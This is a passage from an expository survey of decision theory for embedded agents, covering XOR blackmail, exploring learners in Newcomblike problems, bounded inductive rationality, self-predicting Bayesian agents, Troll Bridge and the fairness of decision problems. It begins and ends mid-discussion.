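| Pay if a letter comes | A letter comes and the agent pays: −1 | No letter comes: −2 | −1.01 |
| Refuse if a letter comes | No letter comes: 0 | A letter comes and the agent refuses: −2 | −0.02 |

The same disasters happen under both policies. The agent that pays also receives a letter in 99% of rounds, because the blackmailer writes to agents that pay.

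LICDT draws the wrong conclusion from its trials because it sees only a selected part of them. Imagine 10,000 rounds in which a fair coin decides whether the agent would pay, and the blackmailer can foresee the result. The coin has nothing to do with disasters, so about 50 of the 5,000 would-be payers and 50 of the 5,000 would-be refusers suffer one. But letters go only to the 4,950 payers without a disaster and the 50 refusers with one. An agent that studies only the rounds with letters finds that no payer suffered a disaster and every refuser did, even though paying makes no difference to the disaster rate across all the rounds.

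### What a trial can't rule out

Demski concludes that an agent can't learn that a better-informed predictor is causally upstream of its choice if it assumes it can run randomised trials. Suppose the agent finds a correlation between its exploratory actions and a prediction. Nothing should affect which action a fair coin selects, so randomisation is supposed to rule out every explanation except that the action caused the prediction. The agent must therefore treat the prediction as downstream, even if the predictor sealed it in an envelope yesterday.

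A causal decision theorist can accept this reasoning but reject its assumption. The "coin" is the statement S, a logical fact that looks random to the agent and to every efficient program, but that a predictor with enough computing power can work out in advance. Such a predictor resembles a doctor who sees the allocation list before a trial starts and selects the patients accordingly, which makes the results untrustworthy. On this view, LICDT wrongly concludes from a flawed experiment that its actions cause predictions.

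The objection is sound if the agent wants to know about physical causes. But it doesn't give the agent a better experiment, because a strong enough predictor can predict any source of chance inside a deterministic agent. A defender of logical causality can add that the misreading earns the agent 9 more each time in Newcomb's problem. In XOR blackmail, the agent loses about 1 per round by the same misreading, so earnings alone can't show whether it is a good habit.

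Demski thinks that LIEDT and LICDT agree in both problems because three conditions hold: their choices are ratifiable, they obey the Law of Logical Causality, and an action yields the same utility whether or not the agent is exploring. He builds the last condition into his definition of a fair decision problem. He expected the three together to imply that CDT and EDT coincide, but didn't have a formal analysis. He proved only that the two agents converge to the same behaviour when utility depends on the action alone and no two actions have equal utility. For a broader class of problems, he conjectured that the agents can converge to the same mixed strategies if one can vary the logical inductor.

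### Refusing for an absurd reason

Demski later found that an agent of this type can refuse the blackmailer after all, but for what he called "an absolutely terrible reason." The result depends on the exploration rule. Suppose the agent replaces S with a probabilistic chicken rule, under which it does something else if it becomes more than 1 − ε sure of what it will do, and suppose disasters are much rarer than ε.

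Letters come either because the agent would pay or because of a disaster. If disasters happen in one round in a million and the agent would pay in at least 1% of rounds, then the probability that it pays when a letter arrives is at least about 99.99%. The inductor learns this after enough letters. With ε = 1%, the chicken rule makes the agent refuse whenever its confidence that it will pay is above 99%, which contradicts the assumption that it would pay in at least 1% of rounds. To keep its confidence at or below 99%, the agent can be ready to pay in only about one round in 10,000.

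So in nearly every round, the blackmailer simulates the agent, finds that it would refuse, and sends nothing. The agent does well, but it refuses *because* it is so confident that it will pay. Its reasoning has nothing to do with whether payment prevents disasters.

The same rule does harm in transparent Newcomb, where the agent sees what is in the boxes before it chooses. Suppose an agent is inclined to leave the $1,000 when both boxes are full. Because the predictor is perfect, the agent sees a full box only when it will one-box. If it saw a full box infinitely often, its confidence that it one-boxes on seeing one would approach 100%, but before that happened, the chicken rule would make it take both. So the agent can see a full box only finitely many times. After that, the predictor always finds that the rule would make the agent two-box if it saw a full box, so it leaves the box empty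 forever.

Demski concluded that this rule is "pretty awful" with perfect predictors, especially when the prediction depends on what the agent would do after a particular observation. He thought other exploration rules did only a little better. The chicken rule keeps an agent from being too certain of its own action, but in transparent Newcomb, getting the money requires being sure of one-boxing.

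### When rewards depend on the policy

Much simpler learners behave in the same way as LIEDT and LICDT, which suggests that the failures of these two agents are not specific to logical inductors. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied such learners in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards what to do. The standard theory assumes that a reward depends on the situation and the action. In the paper's *Newcomblike decision processes*, rewards and changes of situation can also depend directly on the learner's policy, which here means the probability it gives to each action in each situation.

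The motivating example is a self-driving car. Suppose the car decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively, and other drivers don't know which. The trial may show that careful driving prevents enough accidents to be worth the longer journeys. But once many such cars are on the road and people know they drive carefully, other drivers start cutting in front of them. Journeys get even longer, and some of the safety gain disappears. The daily trial measured only the effect of careful actions, so it missed how other drivers respond to a policy they know is careful.

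The learners keep a running estimate of the reward for each action and increasingly take the action with the highest estimate, while still trying every action infinitely often. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner's policy converges, and its estimates are accurate in the limit, the policy it converges to must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it still takes has the highest expected reward given that policy. Otherwise another action would eventually have a higher estimate, and the learner would shift towards it.

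In their version of Newcomb's problem, let p be the probability that the learner's policy gives to one-boxing. The predictor knows this policy but not the action drawn from it, so the expected rewards are:

One box: 10p

Both boxes: 10p + 5

A learner with this policy earns 5 + 5p on average, so the best policy is to always one-box and earn 10. But for any given p, two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing, so always two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy. A learner that almost always one-boxes at first finds that it earns nearly 15 on the few occasions when it two-boxes. It then two-boxes more often, which lowers p, and it ends up earning 5.

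A one-boxing learner ends up worse off because it explores. For learners that stop trying some actions, Bell and colleagues can prove only that the actions still in use must be equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including one-boxing. A learner that settled early on one-boxing could go on earning 10, because it would never discover the 15. If instead the predictor forecasts the action itself with some fixed accuracy, and the learner can't randomise unpredictably, the reward depends on the action alone. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and a learner that explores finds that one-boxing earns more when the predictor is accurate enough.

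By Kakutani's theorem, a ratifiable policy exists whenever rewards and changes of situation vary continuously with the policy, but a learner may not reach it. In Death in Damascus, the man's only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that puts most of its probability on whichever action currently looks best never mixes evenly, so its policy never settles. A "softmax" learner gives better-looking actions smoothly more probability and gradually favours the best-looking one more strongly. The researchers ran thousands of simulations of this learner on a variant in which the man gets 5 instead of 0 if Death catches him in Aleppo, and still gets 10 for escaping. The only ratifiable policy there is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, which is also the best policy. The learner found it reliably if it shifted towards the best-looking action slowly enough.

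Slowness doesn't always help. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is an even mixture, but a softmax learner close to that mixture tends to move away from it, and they prove that its policy almost surely never settles. They also simulate rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that plays each move with the learner's own probabilities, where a loss subtracts ten times as much as a win adds. The simulated learners kept cycling through the moves, and Bell and colleagues conjecture that the cycling never stops.

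### Testing hypotheses instead of actions

In both families of learners, an estimate for a single action can't measure how much reward a policy loses. One response is to stop estimating the reward that untaken actions would have brought. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives a standard for agents with limited computing power in which the only reward defined is the one the agent receives.

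The agent faces an endless series of decision problems. In each, it picks an option, estimates the reward, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also has a set of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward for choosing it. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* must meet two requirements. Its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. And if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must justify ignoring it by following it on some occasions and recording the total reward received minus the total promised. If the agent rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, the record at those rejections must fall without limit.

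One can build such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Small allowances let it try again, but the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so false promises can't dominate for long. The agent needs slightly more computing power than the hypotheses it tests.

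The theorem relevant to Newcomb's problem applies when, in each round, the agent can efficiently identify an option that will bring at least some known amount L if the agent takes it. The agent's long-run average reward is then at least the average of L. To prove this, consider a hypothesis that recommends this option and promises exactly L. The option always brings at least L when taken, so the hypothesis's record never falls, and the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimates must therefore eventually be at least L, and since it may not overestimate, its long-run average reward must be at least the average of L.

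Dividing the usual payoffs in Newcomb's problem by 1,001,000 puts them between 0 and 1. With a perfect predictor, one-boxing then guarantees about 0.999 and two-boxing yields about 0.001. To average 0.999, the agent must one-box in all but a vanishing share of rounds. A hypothesis that promises 1 for two-boxing will occasionally outbid the others, but it loses nearly all of that amount each time it is tested. Oesterheld and colleagues say that their agents generally side with EDT, and give one-boxing as the example.

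The outcome still depends on the predictor. Suppose that the hypotheses can compute P in Demski's first version, where two-boxing brings 10P and one-boxing brings 10P − 1. (The payoffs again need rescaling.) Two-boxing now has the better guarantee, because a hypothesis that recommends it and promises 10P is always right. By the same theorem, the agent therefore two-boxes in all but a vanishing share of rounds. If the forecast is accurate in the long run, P then falls towards 0, and the agent loses the prize just as LIEDT did.

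The new standard matters more when an environment punishes the agent for being predictable. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a safe option gives a reward of 1/2, and a risky option gives 1 if the agent's program takes the safe option on this same problem and 0 otherwise. No agent can know the value of both options and deterministically choose the better one, because its choice would make the other option better. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to almost always take the safe option, because the risky option gives 0 whenever the agent takes it.

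Bandit algorithms usually aim for low *regret*, the gap between what the agent earned and what the best fixed strategy would have earned in the same rounds. An agent that always plays safe has a regret of 1/2 per round, because the risky option "would have" yielded 1. An agent that takes the two options equally often halves its regret to 1/4 per round, but its earnings also fall from 1/2 to 1/4. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore find it implausible to require a rational agent to randomise to minimise regret.

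Two such agents can also play a game against each other. A player's guaranteed amount is the most it can secure with a single fixed move, whatever the other does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, that amount is 1. A theorem shows that for any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than their guaranteed amounts, some pair of agents meets the standard and settles arbitrarily close to that pattern. Mutual cooperation qualifies, although each agent cares only about its reward in the current round. By contrast, learners that minimise regret always end up defecting. But the theorem only shows what is possible. A pattern of 99% mutual defection and 1% mutual cooperation also qualifies, and the standard doesn't favour either pattern.

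### Agents that predict themselves

LIEDT ends up two-boxing because it knows its own policy so well that it learns nothing new from its action. An agent that is still unsure what sort of agent it is can learn from its action. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study Bayesian agents whose hypotheses describe a whole universe, including the agent itself. These agents predict their own actions as well as their observations. When they consider an action, they update their beliefs about which universe they are in, and therefore about other agents that may resemble them. They then choose by conditional expectation, as EDT does.

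Meulemans and colleagues' main theorem on learning assumes that each agent's prior gives some probability to the true universe and never rules out any history or action in advance. In an endlessly repeated game in which all players see each other's moves, agents that meet these conditions come arbitrarily close to what the paper calls a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, where each agent's policy is best by its own beliefs and those beliefs accurately predict what happens. The first condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains agents that reason about the same set of possible universes. They prove that suitable sets of hypotheses exist, using idealised predictors that can answer questions about programs that consult the same predictors.

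They apply this to twins in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs used above (3 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator) and agents that care only about the current round. Each twin is in effect a perfect predictor of the other, but neither knows this at first. Each starts by assigning probability α to the other player being an exact copy of itself, and 1 − α to the other's policy being a separate draw from the same pool of policies.

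Suppose an agent currently thinks that the other is a copy with probability c, and that a player who isn't a copy will cooperate with probability x. Then:

Cooperate: 2c + 2x(1 − c)

Defect: c + (2x + 1)(1 − c)

The difference is 2c − 1, so cooperating is better when the opponent is more likely than not to be a copy. If α is below 50%, both twins start by defecting, but every round in which their moves match is evidence that they are copies. Let m be the probability that a policy drawn from the pool would have defected in every round so far when its opponent did. The odds that the opponent is a copy are then α to (1 − α)m, which rise as m falls.

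If 20% of the pool, weighted by probability, would defect forever against a defector, m falls towards 0.2. An agent with α = 30% would eventually become about 68% sure that it faces a copy, but it switches to cooperation well before then. Its twin switches in the same round, and they cooperate from then on. With α = 10%, an agent's confidence never rises above about 36%, and the twins defect forever. Both outcomes are equilibria in the paper's sense, so which one occurs depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue that simplicity favours a high α, since the description of a universe with two identical agents is roughly half as long as that of one with two different agents of similar complexity.

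Meulemans and colleagues also consider ordinary Bayesian agents, which treat their own policy as separate from the world. Each assigns probability α to the hypothesis that its environment copies its move. These agents also learn to cooperate, under the same condition on α. The earlier agents treat their own cooperation as evidence that their twin will cooperate, whereas these agents believe that their cooperation will make the other player cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues call the second belief causally incorrect, because the twin is a separate player who moves at the same time. A believer in logical causality might accept it as a fair description of how the twins depend on each other. The agents' experience can't settle this, because both beliefs predict the moves and rewards they actually see.

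An agent can also predict everything that happens accurately and still be wrong about actions it never tries. When agents have to learn their rewards, Meulemans and colleagues prove that *any* set of deterministic policies can form a subjective embedded equilibrium, given suitable beliefs. An agent convinced that any departure from its routine would be catastrophic never finds out otherwise, like the agent that takes the $5 forever. A Bayesian agent has some reason to experiment, because information can be valuable later, but earlier work had shown that this is often too weak to overcome a fear of catastrophe. Meulemans and colleagues suggest stronger forms of exploration, such as Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. Nobody has yet adapted Thompson sampling to agents whose own actions are evidence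 about the world.

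## Troll Bridge, where crossing for a bad reason is punished

Better starting beliefs could fix an agent that never tries an action because it began by expecting catastrophe. They don't help in a decision problem found by Sam Eisenstat, where an agent can start with sensible beliefs, reason correctly from them, and still become certain that a harmless action would be a disaster.

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* tells the story of an agent that can cross a bridge or take a worse route through the stream. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. In the simplest version, the agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), and the troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent.

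| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the bridge | +10 | −10 |
| Stay off the bridge | 0 | 0 |

Most people who have thought about it believe that PA is consistent. If they are right, a program that crossed without proving anything first would get 10.

### The proof that the bridge will explode

Demski's first agent acts only on proofs. It checks the possible utilities from highest to lowest, considering crossing before staying at each level, and takes the first action that PA proves will yield the utility being checked. So it looks for a proof that crossing yields +10, then that staying yields +10, then that crossing yields 0, then that staying yields 0. The last of these is easy to prove, so the search never reaches lower utilities.

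This agent follows a chicken rule, although its program doesn't explicitly include one. Suppose PA proved that the agent does not cross. PA would then also prove "if the agent crosses, U = +10", because a conditional with a false "if" part is true. The agent looks for a proof of that statement first, so it would cross.

Let D be the statement "if the agent crosses, U = −10". The argument temporarily assumes that (a) PA proves D and (b) the agent crosses. The last column shows which of these assumptions each line still depends on.

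| Line | Claim | Reason | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PA proves D. | Assumption | a |
| 2 | The agent crosses. | Assumption | b |
| 3 | PA proves that crossing yields +10, or PA proves that crossing yields 0. | The agent crosses only if it finds one of these proofs. | b |
| 4 | PA proves that the agent does not cross. | By lines 1 and 3, PA proves that crossing would yield two different utilities. | a, b |
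| 5 | PA proves "if the agent crosses, U = +10". | The "if" part is false, by line 4. | a, b |
| 6 | PA proves that the agent crosses. | PA can check the proof in line 5 and trace what the agent does on finding it. | a, b |
| 7 | PA is inconsistent. | Lines 4 and 6 | a, b |
| 8 | U = −10. | The troll's rule, with lines 2 and 7 | a, b |
| 9 | D | Lines 2 to 8 derive U = −10 from crossing. | a |
| 10 | If PA proves D, then D. | Lines 1 to 9 | nothing |
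| 11 | PA proves D. | Löb's theorem, applied to line 10 | nothing |

Line 10 is the kind of trust conditional that Löb's theorem requires, and PA can prove it because the earlier steps only trace the two programs. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that crossing yields −10. If PA is consistent, it can't also prove that crossing yields +10 or 0, since by lines 4 to 7 such a proof would make PA inconsistent. The first proof the agent finds is the one about staying, so it stays.

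A commenter put the argument in everyday terms. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which would also prove that PA is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, so finding a proof that the bridge is safe would be terrible news.

Demski's first write-up made the assumptions in the reverse order and applied Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. Another commenter objected that the theorem can't in general be used inside an assumption. If it could, PA would prove its own inconsistency. Demski's later versions avoid this error by first assuming that PA proves D, as in the table.

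The same commenter, whom Demski calls Stuart, pointed out that the argument fails if the agent crosses by default whenever its search finds nothing. Demski replied that whether an agent behaves sensibly shouldn't depend on such a detail, and that the troll can adapt by also blowing up the bridge when the agent crosses by default. He had not checked the proof for that variant in detail.

Demski doesn't blame this agent for not crossing. It acts only on proofs and can't prove that its own logic is consistent, so it could hardly be expected to trust a bridge whose safety depends on that consistency. He is bothered by the agent's belief about crossing, the action it doesn't take. It should be unsure what would happen, but it is certain of an explosion.

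### When the agent weighs risks

An agent that can take a calculated risk has less excuse for refusing. Demski's second agent has probabilities and gives probability zero to every statement that its logic refutes. It follows three instructions in order:

1. If P(cross) = 0, cross.
2. If P(stay) = 0, stay.
3. Otherwise take the action with the higher conditional expectation, and stay if they are equal.

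The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the first instruction. That instruction would be a bad reason to cross by the agent's own standards, because it exists only to keep the agent's conditional probabilities defined.

This proof is shorter than the previous one. Assume the agent's logic proves D and the agent crosses. The agent is certain of whatever its logic proves, so if P(cross) is above zero, it expects −10 from crossing. It expects 0 from staying, so the third instruction can't have made it cross. The first instruction must have made it cross, so the troll blows up the bridge. So D follows from the assumption that D is provable, and by Löb's theorem D is provable. The agent therefore values crossing at −10 and stays.

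The agent refuses to cross however small the loss is. Every step of the argument still holds if we replace −10 with −L for any positive L, even 0.000001, because the agent only has to prefer 0 to −L.

An agent that weighed the risk would behave differently. Let r be the probability it gives to an explosion if it crosses. Crossing is worth 10(1 − r) − Lr, which is positive whenever r is below 10/(10 + L). If L is 10, the agent should cross if it thinks an explosion is less than 50% likely. If L is 0.000001, it should cross unless it is more than 99.99999% sure of an explosion. Demski's agent refuses because the proof has set r to exactly 1.

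Even if the agent thinks its logic is extremely unlikely to fail, once it has the proof, it gives zero probability to crossing without such a failure. Similarly, the agent that always went left could imagine going right only after a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. But the Troll Bridge agent's belief comes from a proof rather than a lack of experience, and more thinking only makes it surer.

This version assumes an agent that has finished all its logical reasoning. Demski thinks the assumption is unnecessary, because the agent only has to respect the proofs it has seen and eventually see this one. A commenter doubted this. If "provable" means provable in PA, a limited agent might cross because it hasn't found the proof yet, and the derivation fails. If it means "found by this agent's own search", the system proves only finitely many things, and the ordinary form of Löb's theorem doesn't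 apply. Demski chose the second reading and pointed to Critch's version of the theorem for bounded reasoners. He granted that this takes extra assumptions, since a limited search isn't guaranteed to find the right proof.

### Crossing to find out

The agent's refusal is frustrating because it seems that the agent could just walk across and see that nothing happens. Forced exploration would make it cross occasionally. But Demski counts exploration among the dumb reasons, because an agent that crosses as the result of a random process isn't crossing because it's a good idea. This choice isn't arbitrary, because a chain of rules connects the chicken rule to random exploration. In the exploring version, the agent faces the bridge repeatedly, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent is exploring or if PA is inconsistent.

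The same proof works for any given round. Assume that the agent's logic proves D for that round, and that the agent crosses. The agent can also prove that staying yields 0, so comparing the two options would ordinarily have made it stay. It must therefore have been exploring, or its logic is inconsistent, and the bridge explodes in both cases. This shows that D is true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem the agent's logic proves D.

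Demski claims that an exploring agent that takes its beliefs from a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 on each ordinary round and apparently learning that the bridge is safe. Once it finds the proof, it crosses only when it explores, and every one of those crossings ends in an explosion. The explosions agree with the proof, so nothing the agent sees will lead it to cross again outside exploration.

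*Troll Bridge* leaves out the proof of this claim. Demski (2017) had sketched a proof for a related agent in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. That agent uses an early stage of its logical inductor to choose a policy for using the later stages. It gets 5 for staying, 10 for an ordinary crossing and 0 for an exploratory one. The early stage might not have enough computing time to find the proof at first, which would protect the agent for a while. But if the early stage gets more computing time as the rounds go by, however slowly, it eventually finds the proof too. Demski wrote that he had not checked the sketch in detail.

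Paul Christiano didn't believe the result for logical inductors. He suggested a trader that starts with 90% of the market's wealth and trades to make the agent cross. The proof needs prices to follow proved statements closely, and a rich enough trader might prevent that. Demski answered that if a price jumps to 100% as soon as its statement is proved, this trader loses its money immediately. If the price instead rises quickly but not at once, the delay might be enough to block the argument. The result for logical inductors is therefore less certain than the two short proofs for idealised agents.

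### Learners that prove nothing

The troll can also target an ordinary reinforcement learner. The learner doesn't reason logically about what it will do, so it needs no chicken rule, but it still has to explore. Suppose it explores on 2% of rounds and crosses on half of those, and the troll blows up the bridge on every exploratory crossing.

A learner that starts out pessimistic about the bridge crosses only when it explores. It loses 10 each time, which seems to confirm its pessimism, so it never changes its policy. A learner that starts out optimistic enough crosses on every ordinary round. In 100 rounds it makes about 98 ordinary crossings that gain 10 each and one exploratory crossing that loses 10. The average is about 9.8 per crossing, so it keeps crossing. Both policies pass the test that Bell and colleagues derived for learners of this kind, since each looks best to a learner that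 already follows it.

Whether the reinforcement learner ends up crossing depends on its starting beliefs. The proof stops the agents that reason logically from crossing whatever they believed at first, and Demski considers this inevitability the point of the problem. He wouldn't object to an agent that stayed off the bridge because it thought PA was probably inconsistent.

A more hostile troll could make failure inevitable for reinforcement learners too, by blowing up the bridge unless the agent already has a record of successful crossings that justifies another one. No agent could then start such a record. Demski finds this variant uninteresting, because a learner that fails every time it crosses is right to stop. Its beliefs match all the evidence it could ever get, whereas the agent using a logical inductor abandons a crossing that has worked for years.

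### Control over the consistency of arithmetic

Eisenstat originally constructed the problem to refute Scott Garrabrant's conjecture that the length of proofs might show which logical counterfactuals are genuine. Under this conjecture, if PA has a short proof of "if A then B", and only a very long proof or none of "if A then not B", then B would happen if A were true. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent with two actions. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise. Action 2 always pays 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 pays 10, and takes action 2 if not.

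The argument there uses Gödel's theorem directly. Add to PA the axiom "the agent takes action 1 and doesn't get 0", and reason in the enlarged theory:

1. PA is consistent, since otherwise action 1 would have paid 0.
2. The agent took action 1, so its search succeeded and PA proves that action 1 pays 10.
3. PA can verify that the search succeeds, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1, and hence that the agent gets 10.
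4. The added axiom is therefore something PA already proves. Since PA is consistent, the enlarged theory is consistent too.

The enlarged theory has proved its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent theory can do that. So PA refutes the added axiom, which means PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0". PA has no proof of the opposite conditional. By Garrabrant's conjecture, if the agent took action 1, it would get 0, and for the same reason PA would be inconsistent.

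The example doesn't depend on an unlimited search. If the agent considers only proofs up to some length n, PA can prove that action 1 pays 10 by tracing the agent's computation until it takes action 2. But that proof must be longer than n, or the agent would have found it and acted on it. The length of the proof that action 1 pays 0 grows only in proportion to the logarithm of n. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed a repaired conjecture that uses proof length to measure a kind of distance between statements, but Eisenstat found a counterexample to that as well.

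*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* calls the reasoning in the second step "causally backwards". The proof search causes the action, but the argument infers from the action that the search succeeded. This inference is logically valid, but Pearl's *do* operation would cut the link from the search to the action before tracing any consequences. Nobody has a satisfactory equivalent of this operation for logical facts.

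The Law of Logical Causality implies the opposite. Demski's proof-based agent crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent. Suppose an agent that uses probabilities knows this is true of itself and assigns a probability of 0.1% to PA being inconsistent. It then assigns the same probability to crossing. If it learned that PA was consistent, its probability of crossing would fall to zero, and if it learned that PA was inconsistent, that probability would rise to 100%. The law therefore counts the consistency of PA as an effect of whether the agent crosses the bridge.

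When a reader raised this case, Demski agreed that the law seems to have this consequence and that the agent gets into trouble by treating consistency as downstream of its choice. He suspected that the wish to make CDT and EDT agree can't justify the law in this case. The comparison with Newcomb's problem is awkward for a defender of the law. An agent that treats a perfect predictor as downstream one-boxes and gets a million, because agents that one-box do find the box full. But no policy changes whether PA is consistent, so an agent that treats PA's consistency as an effect of crossing gives up 10 and gains nothing.

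One possible defense keeps the law but denies that the agent thinks it controls anything. A commenter compared the agent to someone who jumps off a roof only if he can (falsely) prove that jumping is wise. His jump would reveal that he is insane, but he doesn't choose his sanity by choosing whether to jump. Demski accepts the point about control but objects that the agent *decides* as if it had control. Causal decision theorists have always said the same about EDT, whether or not EDT's followers describe themselves that way.

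Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". In both problems, a hidden fault (a lesion or an inconsistency) would push the agent towards an action and also cause a harm, and the agent avoids the action because taking it would be a sign of the fault. Proof-based agents and EDT agents both reason this way because they add the action to what they know and see what follows. The usual defence of EDT is that a smoker can notice the craving and then learn nothing more from smoking. This defence fails in Troll Bridge because an agent can't establish by introspection that its own logic is consistent. Demski has often defended EDT against the smoking cases, but says his defences don't work here.

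### Whether the agent is right to stay

Some readers see nothing wrong with the agent's reasoning, because anyone who knows its source code and sees it step onto the bridge should conclude that its logic has failed and expect an explosion. The agent correctly reaches the same conclusion about itself. One commenter added that an agent built to act only when certain of its own consistency would never act, and that this would not be a mistake, since the certainty it is looking for doesn't exist.

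The same commenter imagined the agent defending its apparent control over arithmetic. The agent would argue that a rolling ball also controls PA's consistency, since PA would be inconsistent if the ball both stopped and kept rolling. Likewise, if the agent's code implies that it won't cross and it crosses anyway, it makes PA inconsistent. On this defence, people find such control absurd only because they are sure that PA is consistent, which an agent that reasons in PA can't be. Demski answered that PA does prove that the ball won't both stop and keep rolling. An agent using PA can rule out contradictions in the world, but it can't rule out a coded proof of a contradiction in PA. He objected to the agent's certainty of an explosion, to the circularity of that certainty, and to the results, but he didn't find control over consistency absurd in itself.

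Another commenter suggested as a compromise that the agent's conditionals are right for an observer but wrong for the agent while it is deciding. The observer wants to know what crossing would reveal about the agent, but the agent should consider only what crossing would cause. Demski agreed, but this mostly states the problem rather than solving it, because the agent still needs a way to distinguish what crossing would cause from what it would reveal.

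Banning backward reasoning would be the simplest fix, but it may forbid too much. Suppose a bridge is safe exactly when PA proves it is safe. An agent could reason that if it crosses, it must have proved the bridge safe, so the bridge is safe. This backward reasoning seems sane. One reply in the discussion was that the agent doesn't need it, because it can prove such a bridge safe without referring to its own actions.

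Demski tried to show what is wrong with the reasoning with a chess example. A player sees that moving the queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. But the player thinks that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so the move is bad. This looks like a mistake, but Demski conceded in the discussion that similar reasoning can make sense. If someone's skill varies from day to day, a move that looks foolish can be fair evidence that today is a bad day and that more errors will follow. The mistake arises only when the player has no independent reason to think the move foolish, and considers it foolish merely because the sort of player who makes it would make errors afterwards.

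The two main versions of Troll Bridge differ in whether the agent has an independent reason not to cross. The proof-based agent arguably does, because it can't know that crossing is safe and is designed not to take unproven risks. Demski could imagine deciding that its reasoning is sane. The probabilistic agent is free to take risks, so it has no such reason, and even a strong suspicion that crossing is foolish wouldn't justify complete certainty. Anyone who defends its refusal has to explain why a loss of 0.000001 should outweigh a gain of 10, and can only appeal to the Löbian proof itself. The proof is valid, but if the agent crossed because it expected to gain by crossing, the troll would let it pass. This supports Demski's view that the probabilistic agent makes a real mistake, although it doesn't identify a false step.

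One commenter would reason, "I'm generally pretty reasonable, so I think I'll do fine if I cross," and then stop thinking, without finishing the argument. Demski asks what reasoning would tell the agent to stop there. If that reasoning is based on the proof, the agent is already in trouble. The proof is also short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its beliefs about everything else are still poor. Returning to an earlier state of belief after finding the proof has a similar problem, because the agent must use the dangerous information to decide to go back, and it may later be able to work out why it did.

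Others object that the troll makes the test unfair, but whether it does depends on what makes a decision problem fair. Demski's own standard is that the troll should punish only reasoning that supporters of the theory being tested would call bad. Some supporters of proof-based decision theory say that its agent may reasonably regard consistency as under its control, so they don't accept that the agent reasons badly.

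### The dilemma over the chicken rule

All the versions that defeat a logical reasoner rely on some form of the chicken rule. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent with this rule judged the bill it didn't take by situations in which the rule had fired. This did no harm because the bill was worth the same in those situations. The troll makes crossing in those situations worth −10, and the agent judges the bridge by them because it has no others to consider.

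Dropping the rule would bring back the spurious proofs, which Demski considers a much more common danger than trolls. For the simple agents that Benson-Tilsen studied, playing chicken is the only way to guarantee the best action. The rule keeps these agents safe in ordinary problems but leaves them exposed to any environment that punishes them for acting because the rule fired.

Demski describes this as a catch-22. A different way of blocking spurious proofs might escape it, but that would probably require a full account of logical counterfactuals, and some proposed accounts fail on variants of the same problem. For instance, counterfactuals based on proof length generalise the chicken rule and have the same weakness. One could instead concede that Troll Bridge is too hard and that any agent which reasons about its own logic will be vulnerable to something like it. In the discussion of the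 post, Demski was more willing to concede this than to call the agent's belief about the bridge reasonable. He later preferred a third option, in which an agent's expectations about its actions are corrected by experience and don't have to agree with every implication it can prove.

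## When a decision problem is fair, and whether blocking experiments is unfair

When a theory does badly in a decision problem, its defenders can reply that the problem was rigged. Causal decision theorists said this about Newcomb's problem decades before Troll Bridge, and it is now the main defence of agents that learn by exploring.

### "Why ain't you rich?"

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, grant that one-boxers tend to leave as millionaires and two-boxers don't. They think this shows only that if someone predicts behaviour very well and pays handsomely for predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Arif Ahmed and Huw Price argue against CDT on the grounds that it commits its followers to an option that leaves them worse off, since everyone can see beforehand that one-boxing pays more on average.

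Two-boxers object that the one-boxer was offered more money. Of two people who face the same boxes, the one who takes both always ends up $1,000 ahead. James Joyce has a character called Rachel make this argument. She takes the extra money and is poorer than Irene, who refuses it. Rachel admits that she would be better off if she were the type to refuse. But she is wishing for the options Irene had, and this doesn't commit her to approving of Irene's choice.

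Yudkowsky finds Rachel's wish peculiar. She doesn't want Irene's genes or upbringing. The opaque box was full only because Irene takes one box, and it would have been full for anyone else who did so, for whatever reason. This is a fair reply to Schwarz's comparison with hair colour, since nobody becomes blonde by pressing "blonde". It won't persuade a two-boxer who thinks Rachel's choice comes too late to change the type of person the predictor saw.

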